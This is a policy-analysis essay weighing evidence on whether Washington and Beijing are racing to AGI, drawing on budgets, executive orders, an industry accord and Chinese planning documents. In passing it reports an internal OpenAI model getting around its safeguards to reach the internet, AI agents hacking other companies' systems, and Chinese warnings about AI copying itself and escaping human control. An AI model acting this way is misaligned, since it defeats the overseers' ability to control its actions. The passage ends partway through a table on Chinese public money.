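If Trump believes this literally, he has a strong motive to race to AGI. But he has not said what the winner must build, or how anyone would know the race was over. He also began these remarks while arguing against a slowdown, and a president who simply disliked regulation would have found the same line useful. Repeating the slogan for three months added little to the evidence. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, used a milder version while accepting that AI needs "some guardrails".

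Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has used both meanings. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026). But in a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation "set the global standard". Countries usually set standards by having many users, so this remark is closer to Sacks's contest for markets. Quaggin also quotes Senator Jim Banks, who called AI "a moral race" at an event about export controls. None of these officials described a government programme to reach AGI.

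### Where the civilian money goes

The Genesis Mission is the civilian programme that sounds most like such an effort. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes it as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI and strengthen American leadership. The order directs the department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and data, and to provide AI models for particular fields of science. A model that predicts how a new alloy will behave could be very valuable without being a step toward AGI. The order itself provided no money, since a president cannot appropriate funds.

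Congress had already provided some money in the tax and spending law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It appropriated $150 million for the Energy Department to prepare laboratory data for AI and begin work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. That is too little to suggest that Congress was funding a push for superintelligence, although many researchers expect AI that improves itself to be the quickest route there. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in awards for Genesis, including a shared computing platform, a consortium to build scientific models, and laboratory automation. The awards may include some of the $150 million, so the two figures should not be added together.

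The annual budgets are larger but harder to interpret, because agencies spread AI research across many programmes. For fiscal 2026 Trump asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic computer science, by more than half, to $3.9 billion. He also proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by roughly a seventh, to about $7.1 billion, but keeping AI research at both agencies at about its existing level. Congress refused most of the cuts, and in January 2026 it gave the foundation $8.75 billion and the Office of Science $8.4 billion.

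Trump therefore treated AI as a priority, in that he spared it from cuts. But he did not ask for a surge in these agencies' AI funding. President Kennedy's successors, by contrast, did not hold Apollo's budget level. Trump's cuts elsewhere would also have reduced the training of future researchers. It is too early to make the comparison with fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, because the government has had little time to spend that year's money.

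None of these lines pays for a general-purpose frontier model. The nearest thing to an exception is Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell chips that the Energy Department and the chipmaker Nvidia announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It could train a large general model if the government decided to use it that way. But its announced purpose is science, and the department planned it as a partnership with companies, so for now it is better evidence that the government could train such a model than that it intends to. Who gets time on the machine could help show whether a state AGI programme is starting.

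Private spending is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The table divides that figure by each federal sum.

| Federal sum | What it pays for | Rung on the ladder | Four companies' 2026 spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million, July 2025 law | Laboratory data and scientific models | Appropriation | about 4,300 |
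| $320 million, Genesis awards | Computing platform, scientific models, automation | Announced awards | about 2,000 |
| $8.4 billion, Office of Science, fiscal 2026 | All of its research, from particle physics to computing | Appropriation | about 77 |
| $8.75 billion, National Science Foundation, fiscal 2026 | All fields of science it supports | Appropriation | about 74 |

The four companies planned to spend $150 million about every two hours. Even if both science agencies had spent their entire budgets on AI, the companies would have outspent them by 38 to 1. The comparison is rough because the company figure is a plan for a calendar year and some of the data centres will run ordinary cloud services. Halving the company figure still leaves a ratio of 19 to 1.

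In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the National Security Commission on AI's target of $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. Congress has not come close to funding that target, which was itself only about a quarter of Berg and Ho's Manhattan Project benchmark.

The $500 billion for Stargate was a private target, though people sometimes count it as public money. Trump announced the project at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI described it as a new company that intended to invest the money in data centres over four years. Its first shareholders were to be those three firms and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, so the only government with a stake was a foreign one. The American government was to help the project get built, and Trump promised emergency declarations to get it electricity.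 The announcement therefore counts as a statement on the ladder of government evidence.

### Racing through companies

The small federal budget does not rule out a race, because the government could be racing through private companies, as Triolo's account of American policy suggests. Trump's promise to Stargate is a good example of what that would look like.

In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available for them. The same week, the Energy Department picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, and invited companies to build AI data centres on them with their own money. Biden had also offered federal land for data centres shortly before he left office, so the policy has outlasted a change of party.

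In other cases, though, the administration put different goals ahead of speed. In August 2025 it halted work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80% complete, when data centre developers badly needed electricity. A judge let construction resume a month later. Its trade policy was also mixed. Officials exempted computers and chips from the broad tariffs of April 2025, which saved AI companies a great deal of money, but in June they doubled tariffs on steel and aluminium, which go into every data centre. A government that cared about AGI above all else would have had little reason to halt the wind farm or raise the metal tariffs.

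The administration has not got all the limits on state AI laws that it wanted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the 2025 budget bill. Congress had been hearing for months that America would lose the race, so nearly every senator either was willing to risk that or did not believe it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A year later, Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that states had so far led AI regulation.

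Trump's support for data centres deserves more weight than his slogans because it is politically risky. Many communities oppose the buildings over electricity bills, water and farmland, and the Associated Press reported that politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from them before the midterm elections of November 2026. Trump kept backing them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked him whether this could hurt Republicans, he answered that the companies would make communities "happy".

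A president might support data centres anyway because he thinks the country must win a race to AGI, but also because he wants economic growth or wants to please his donors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Since any of these motives could lead to the same behaviour, support for data centres is only modest evidence of a race.

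Help that only an AGI effort needs would distinguish them. The government could, for example, reserve scarce chips for the leading developer or pay a company to reach a particular level of capability by a certain date. Faster permits don't distinguish them, because a company can use the resulting data centre to train a frontier model or to generate advertisements, and the government doesn't choose which.

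### Control over the newest models

In June 2026 the administration began to make some of those choices, though they concerned who could use models, not what companies should build. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he attributes America's lead partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges that advanced AI raises new security problems. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The shorter period is consistent with a government wanting its companies to move quickly.

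Within two weeks, however, the White House had forced Anthropic to disable new frontier models after an abrupt export ban, Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*. In *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, Combs (2026) described swift opposition to the change of policy. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

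This episode is hard to reconcile with Sacks's idea of winning, because nobody can run on the American stack if the American government has switched it off. It fits better with the argument in AI Frontiers that a state which expects AI to decide a war will keep its best models away from rivals, even if that means losing sales. Anyone who believes that Washington is racing for a decisive advantage can therefore fairly cite the episode as evidence.

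But concern about cybersecurity is a simpler explanation. The June order was mostly about cybersecurity, and a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands whether or not anyone is racing. The restrictions also did nothing to make the next model arrive sooner, and if anything would have delayed it, since developers pay for training partly with revenue from customers. The restrictions are good evidence that officials had come to see frontier models as a security matter, but only fair evidence that officials wanted to reach AGI first.

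The restrictions do weaken one reason for doubting that a race could start. In 2026 the administration took control of access to the leading models within weeks, whereas in 2024 it was natural to assume that a US government takeover of frontier AI would need a new law, a large budget and years of preparation. The administration would need more authority, and probably much more money, to direct how companies use their chips, but going from controlling access to directing development is a smaller step than it seemed when Kuiken made his proposal.

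### The accord and the new name for AI

By September the administration was under pressure over safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court could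 enforce it. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." On that reading, the accord fits a race run through companies quite well, since it answered public alarm without requiring anyone to slow down, but it fits a president who dislikes regulation just as well. The accord also left open future "laws or regulations", and Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. A government determined to reach AGI first at any cost would have had little reason to raise either.

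The work that followed was about safety too. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October. Its job included reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), which suggests that Washington was not pursuing a single plan. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

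These deadlines are slight evidence against a race. Audits take time from the engineers who understand the models best, and a serious finding could embarrass a company into delaying a release. The effect is small because a company can keep training during an audit. A racing government can also care about safety. During the Apollo program, NASA stopped flying crews for about twenty months after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and it still reached the Moon first.

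On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The new term could mislead anyone who uses official statements as evidence, because the order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including spam filters. An agency that requests money for "super intelligence" in 2027 may therefore want only ordinary software, such as a program that sorts its mail.

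The new name is weak evidence that the government's programmes have changed, and it could even hide a real change. If the government did begin a programme to build superintelligence in the ordinary sense, its budget documents might look much like those of a programme to answer taxpayers' questions. To tell the two apart, readers will have to look at what each programme buys, and especially at how much computing power it uses for training.

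### When the companies slowed down

Two American developers gave Washington a rare test in late 2026 by pausing or delaying work on their models. OpenAI paused work on its most powerful models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model until at least January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety.

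A six-week delay should have alarmed a government that was relying on these companies to win a race. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay uses up about 12% to 23% of the lead. If being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, no government would casually give up that much of its lead.

The administration's public response was mild. Trump had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, before either company's delay became an issue. But he signed the accord during OpenAI's pause, with Brockman among the executives at the White House, and praised the industry for "tremendous self-policing". Neither Lotz nor the Associated Press reported any White House reaction to Anthropic's delay. Three days after Amodei announced it, the task force met Anthropic and the other signatories, according to The Jerusalem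 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The meeting produced deadlines for auditors and safety controls, but none for resuming training.

This is evidence against a state race, and stronger evidence than speeches, because it shows what officials did when speed and caution conflicted. But officials may have complained in private. They may also have concluded that the delay hardly mattered, since several other strong American companies carried on and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

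Amodei wants to stay ahead but also supports a slowdown. In the essay announcing the delay, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he also asked the government to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Officials could hold the same two views. A much harder test would come if all the leading American developers stopped for several months while Chinese companies kept going. If Washington accepted that as calmly as it accepted Anthropic's six-week delay, it would be very hard to argue that it was racing to AGI.

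## What China's national plans say about AGI

The Chinese government publishes its priorities in long planning documents, which are on the second rung of the ladder of evidence. They contain a lot about AI but very little about AGI, and translators disagree about whether the few relevant words refer to AGI at all.

### How Chinese plans work

Each five-year plan starts with the Communist Party, whose Central Committee issues recommendations. The government turns these into a detailed outline, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, adopts it. Between five-year plans, the State Council, China's cabinet, issues plans and "opinions" on single subjects. The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party, publishes short accounts of its meetings. Each March, the premier gives the legislature a work report covering the year ahead.

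*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, counts five-year plans among China's most authoritative documents because they shape officials' incentives, budgets and regulations for years. But some parts of the plans bind officials much more tightly than others. Since 2006, planners have labelled some numerical targets "binding" and others "expected", and most of the text has no numerical target. Paul Triolo, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), thinks the plans long ago became high-level guidance.

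Ministries, provinces and cities then write their own plans, and local officials often overdo it. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says in the same forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. A new data centre in a Chinese province may therefore show only what an official there thought would please Beijing. Companies adapt too. Charles Sun of Yale says the AI developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, adjusted its models to run on Chinese chips before the latest plan was final, because public contracts already required this in practice. Sun adds that the state is not telling firms which models to build.

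### From the 2017 plan to AI+

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, also listed fields of basic research. *China's Advanced AI Research*, by Georgetown's CSET, examines three of them: conventional AI, AI modelled on the brain, and brain-computer interfaces. It concludes that China saw this work as moving toward general AI.

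If they are right, the ambition is older than ChatGPT, but it was not urgent. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doesn't. The Skeptic points out that in the years before ChatGPT, officials cared most about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. The government's AI "megaproject" turned out to fund dozens of small research projects.

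In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the need to develop 通用人工智能, a term that can mean AGI, and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had not used the term before. The Believer asks why they would choose it that spring, when so many people were talking about AGI, if they meant something else.

The Skeptic answers by pointing to what officials did next. Party newspapers usually explain new phrases from the Politburo. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily* explained this one as AI that can do many tasks rather than just one, and added that it was still in its early stages. The industry ministry included the term in a funding round alongside the metaverse, and hoped for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced their own initiatives, which looked beyond language models to brain-inspired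 methods but emphasised uses in healthcare, government services and city management. This is good evidence of how the bureaucracy understood the Politburo in 2023, but it doesn't show what the same words meant three years later.

The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 are the clearest statement of what Beijing wants from AI in the near term. The name refers to combining AI with manufacturing, science and other fields. The State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats these numbers as aspirations meant to guide officials and firms. They are still informative because they measure how widely people use AI, and a government trying to reach AGI first would have more reason to set a target for what its best model can do.

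### The clause in the five-year plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, covers the years to 2030. The clause that caused excitement abroad is in chapter 12, in a section on models and algorithms. In the English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the plan encourages innovation in several technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It gives no date, budget or responsible ministry for that goal.

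The technologies in the first half of that sentence are multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text; AI agents; embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines; and swarm intelligence, in which many systems work together. The next sentence promotes general-purpose language models alongside models for particular industries, with valuable applications driving improvements in both. The chapter's section on computing includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which an AGI programme would probably need, but also cheaper computing for small firms. Chapter 13 applies AI+ to six areas, with plans for AI companions, teaching assistants and robots that do dangerous jobs. Chapter 14 covers risk and calls for security assessments, early warnings and emergency responses.

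The plan mentions general intelligence once more, in a box on frontier science, where the drafters promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan called the chapter 12 clause the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, which overlooks this passage. "Build" is a much firmer verb than "explore", but the promise comes at the end of an entry on brain science that is mostly about diagnosing and treating brain diseases. The same box has a separate entry on AI, which covers chips, software and algorithms but doesn't mention general intelligence.

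The drafters used their most urgent language for technologies other than AGI. They promised "unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* quotes an article in the Central Party School's journal that gives America's Genesis Mission as one example of what such measures might be. AGI's absence from the list is evidence against a race. However, a government that cannot buy the best chips would need to make its own before it could do much else, so the emphasis on chips would also fit a country preparing to race later.

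AI as a whole has become more important in the plans. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. The premier's one-year work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing considers AGI worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. When the head of the state planning commission described the plan's AI goals to reporters, he cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030.

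### One phrase, two translations

The clause in chapter 12 uses the same term the Politburo used in 2023, 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The first two mean "in general use" and are also used for all-purpose tools and interchangeable parts. EUCLERA's translators chose "general AI", and Costigan chose "general-purpose AI". AI Safety in China used "AGI" but warned that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the same connotations.

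| Text | Read as "general-purpose AI" | Read as "AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | A reaction to chatbots that can do many tasks | The first interest in AGI from China's top leaders |
| Five-year plan, chapter 12 | Support for versatile AI of several kinds | A plan to investigate AGI, without a date or budget |
| Five-year plan, brain science box | A neuroscience project with uses in computing | State support for a second route to AGI |

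The choice of translation matters a lot under Bayes' rule. Almost any government with an AI industry would call for more versatile AI, so if the clause means that, an observer's estimate of the probability of a race stays at 20%. If the clause means AGI, and 80% of racing states and 40% of other states would put such a clause in a public plan, the estimate rises to 33%. These inputs are again only illustrative, but with them a race is still less likely than not, even under the stronger translation.

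For 2026, "AGI" is probably the better translation of 通用人工智能. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the drafters use a different term for general-purpose large models in the next sentence, which suggests that they meant something else by 通用人工智能. Usage in the official press also supports this reading. In January 2026, a *People's Daily* commentator contrasted people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 with how they talk about superintelligence, as if the first were a stage on the way to the second. In July, Zhong Yan, writing on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, used the term to paraphrase Elon Musk's warning that AI might escape human control once developers achieve AGI.

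The drafters may also have liked the ambiguity, which lets researchers pursue AGI with official approval without committing the state to something that may not work. Either way, the phrase "exploring pathways" suggests that the drafters are unsure how to reach AGI and in no great hurry.

### The case that Beijing wants diffusion

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the plans should be taken more or less at face value. He told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries at once. He said Americans judge every new result by whether it brings AGI closer, while China's leaders look at the same results without assuming where they lead. But he also calls AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". Kyle Chan's testimony to Congress was similar.

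Concordia AI found that many passages on AI in the five-year plan repeat the AI+ opinions almost word for word, and it interprets the plan's short reference to AGI as a sign that Beijing remains focused on nearer applications. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules before releasing it to the public. Vice premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, also said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer reasonably dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy, but the delay to Baidu's chatbot is harder to dismiss.

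Articles for a Chinese audience are useful because their authors have less reason to reassure Americans. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory periodical, that AI is a new kind of "production tool" and that people do not really want to create a separate mind. Yang argued that the world is moving from a contest over model size to one over practical use, where China has the advantage, and that China should therefore stop imitating the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity.

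But Yang also admitted that China still depends on others for its best training chips. A country that can't get enough chips has a reason to conclude that they matter less than people think. If this preference for applications comes partly from scarcity, it could weaken once Chinese factories make enough good chips.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no centralised push to build it. ChinaTalk made this judgement in early 2025, but nothing in the AI+ opinions or the five-year plan overturns it.

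### The case that China is seeking AGI by several routes

William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang have long argued that this view misses half of what China is doing. CSET, where they work, agrees that China is ahead of America in spreading AI through society, but says China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". By CSET's account, China is working simultaneously on large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that link brains to computers, and embodied AI, so American analysts who look only for large language models would miss most of this work.

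This argument also explains why so much official writing is about applications. Many prominent Chinese scientists believe that AI will become generally intelligent by acting in the physical world and learning from the results. On this view, putting AI into factories and streets is a way to pursue AGI, so plans to deploy AI widely may also be plans for AGI.

The fullest evidence comes from one city, Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) draws on Chinese news reports, official notices and institutes' websites to describe two projects in the same high-tech zone.

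The first began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's administrators announced a Wuhan platform for 通用人工智能. A new institute, with a planned staff of 200 researchers, helped develop a multimodal model called Zidong Taichu, which runs at the city's AI computing centre. By September 2024 the centre was reportedly serving 300 companies.

The second project started in November 2022, when Peking University led the creation of an institute whose chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu also heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. His group is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people in which AI agents interact and officials can try out policies. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said it could help manage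 very large cities and monitor the movement of people. His colleagues describe it as a form of AGI driven by values, which would learn from human activity as well as text.

Hannas and colleagues show that state-funded scientists in China are openly trying to build AGI, have had institutes and computing power for years, and favour methods that most American developers do not. The diffusion reading tends to leave these facts out. The translation dispute hardly matters for Zhu's group, since he plainly means human-like intelligence. The Huawei platform is less clear, because its immediate aim was to put AI into Wuhan's industry and science, and "general-purpose AI platform" would describe that well.

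The inference from Wuhan to the whole country is weaker. Chinese governments often try a policy in one city first, and the authors cite two earlier cases in which Wuhan played a role, along with similar research at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. But the line they quote about starting in Wuhan and "serving the whole country" comes from one institute's website, and institutes everywhere hope to expand. The authors treat a research guide from China's National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, but the passage they quote describes realistic simulations in general and doesn't mention Wuhan or its project.

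The paper's introduction goes further and says that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race between China and America to build AGI, which it describes as a goal of the Chinese government as well as of companies. As support, it cites DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET paper on Chinese institutions doing AGI research. These sources show that people in China are pursuing AGI, but there is little evidence from Wuhan of exceptional resources or of an effort to get there first. The AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in 2024, little more than 1% of what the whole city expected to have in 2025. The simulator would be useful for surveillance and city planning even if it never led to AGI.

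China could be racing even though it is trying several routes to AGI. The Manhattan Project developed several ways of making bomb fuel at the same time because nobody knew which would work. But the Manhattan Project paid for factories to try them, whereas China's brain-inspired and embodied projects look more like ordinary research programmes.

Qian's account fits the evidence better than the strongest version of either side's case. It describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near. In this account, the push for AGI comes mostly from scientists rather than top leaders. The scientists present their work as a contribution to AI+ to win support, and some of their ideas reach the leadership. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed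 the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi. The technologies listed in the five-year plan closely match what such scientists had been recommending.

Qian also warns against relying on official vocabulary. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. American researchers would call this a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but the laboratory did not use the term. Someone who searched Chinese documents only for "AGI" would have missed the report.

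### What company leaders want

Chinese executives are much less cautious than the planners. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, has said its research concerns superintelligence and how to align it, and aims to lead the world. The head of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

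Wu's reasoning is openly commercial. He expects AGI to do more than 80% of what people can do and, because wages make up half of the world's output, concludes that it would create the world's largest industry. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it profits if customers believe him and start renting chips now. In an interview, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described how a model could learn from the physical world in a continuous loop, but he was speaking shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

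Liang is the most credible of the three. When he first talked about AGI, DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress, because his hedge fund paid for everything. He also complained that Chinese investors wanted quick profits, which suggests he wasn't trying to raise money from them. He may still have talked about AGI to attract talented engineers. Thompson reports that Liang was still devoted to building AGI in a leaked transcript of a closed meeting in May 2026. This is consistent with his earlier remarks, but it is weaker evidence than a leak would normally be, because this time he was talking to investors.

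Chinese AI companies' ambitions have lately become more specific. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chorzempa, who describes himself as an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He also thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can let American companies solve the hard safety problems first. A fast follower may work very hard without expecting to finish first. Robin Li of Baidu, however, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

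In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, wrote a blog post, translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, about helping to build systems that would soon do his job as well as he could. He reasoned that if he stopped, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. The race he describes is between companies, though his account includes some rivalry between countries.

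There is little sign that Beijing has adopted the companies' goal, so their statements are little evidence about the state. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. In the meeting with Xi, executives from hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats. The work report that Liang had discussed with Li repeated the AI+ initiative from the previous year's report and added lines about applying large models and selling AI-enabled phones. ChinaTalk's Skeptic concludes that if Liang asked for a push toward AGI, he did not get one.

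### The security minister and the Party journal

In the second half of 2026, Chinese officials talked more about the dangers of advanced AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese regulators had already been preparing for a loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a 2024 safety framework, issued under the internet regulator's guidance, which acknowledged that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

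Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and asked for much stronger AI security. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that his main worry was damage to social stability from deepfakes and influence campaigns, followed by cyberattacks that steal sensitive information. He did not mention human extinction.

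Chen's essay matters because he runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, but it is not binding, and he does not set the country's policy on developing AI. He asked more for protection than for faster development. Still, the essay shows that a senior official sees the most advanced American models as a threat, which might eventually lead a government to decide that it needs equally powerful ones. China's state-run *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic.

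*Qiushi* is the Party's main journal of theory, and officials read it to learn how the leadership thinks. On 16 November it published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Translation is a problem here too, since some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

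An article in *Qiushi* ranks well below a five-year plan or a Politburo decision, and this one may express only the journal's own view. Its timing is also somewhat suspicious, because a solemn warning would have been useful preparation for Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen three days later. According to Trump, the two leaders agreed there on "joint guardrails" for AI. The article leans toward caution but does not call for slowing down. In July Zhong Yan had taken a similar position on the journal's website, arguing that the right response to the risk was to govern AI faster and certainly not to stop developing it.

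The article weakens one part of the Skeptic's case. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that nobody in China's leadership was "feeling the AGI". The Believer replied that people who fear extinction from AI must think extremely powerful AI is possible. If *Qiushi* reflects the leaders' views, at least some of them now think it is. That belief would give them a reason to restrain AI and a reason to want it before America has it, but so far they have publicly concluded only that they should restrain it.

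## Chinese public money, company spending and computing power

China's official texts are ambiguous about what Beijing wants. But training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so a decision to reach AGI first should show in what China spends and in who gets to use its computers. In July 2023, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI thought the spending already showed it. He told a House subcommittee that China was "on track to spend roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" that year, and he also called AI "China's Apollo Project" (House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024).

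### The three-to-one claim

Wang's ratio appears to rest on a forecast by the market research firm IDC, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN publicised in *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023). IDC expected spending in China's AI industry to reach $14.75 billion that year. If this was Wang's source, he was comparing spending by all customers in China, public and private, with spending by the US government alone. Later in the same testimony he dropped the word "Government" and said that "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China". That is a broader claim, and it is false. IDC put China at only about 10% of the world total.

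A fair comparison of government AI funding probably favours China. Recorded Future, a security intelligence company, judged in 2025 that government-led AI funding in China likely exceeded that of the American federal and state governments combined. Wang may therefore have been right that China's government spends more, but IDC's forecast does not support a ratio of three.

Between the two countries as a whole, the ratio runs the other way. Bank of America's highest estimate of all Chinese capital expenditure on AI in 2025, public and private, was $98 billion. Four American companies alone spent at least $350 billion, or 3.6 times as much. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute and calls China an adversary with "grand ambitions", told Congress that capital was one of its weaknesses. (The point also helps his argument that China has to steal American technology.)

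### Where the public money goes

Chinese public money reaches AI through at least five channels, and their headline figures measure very different things.

| Channel | Headline figure | Period | What the figure counts | How much could reach frontier models |
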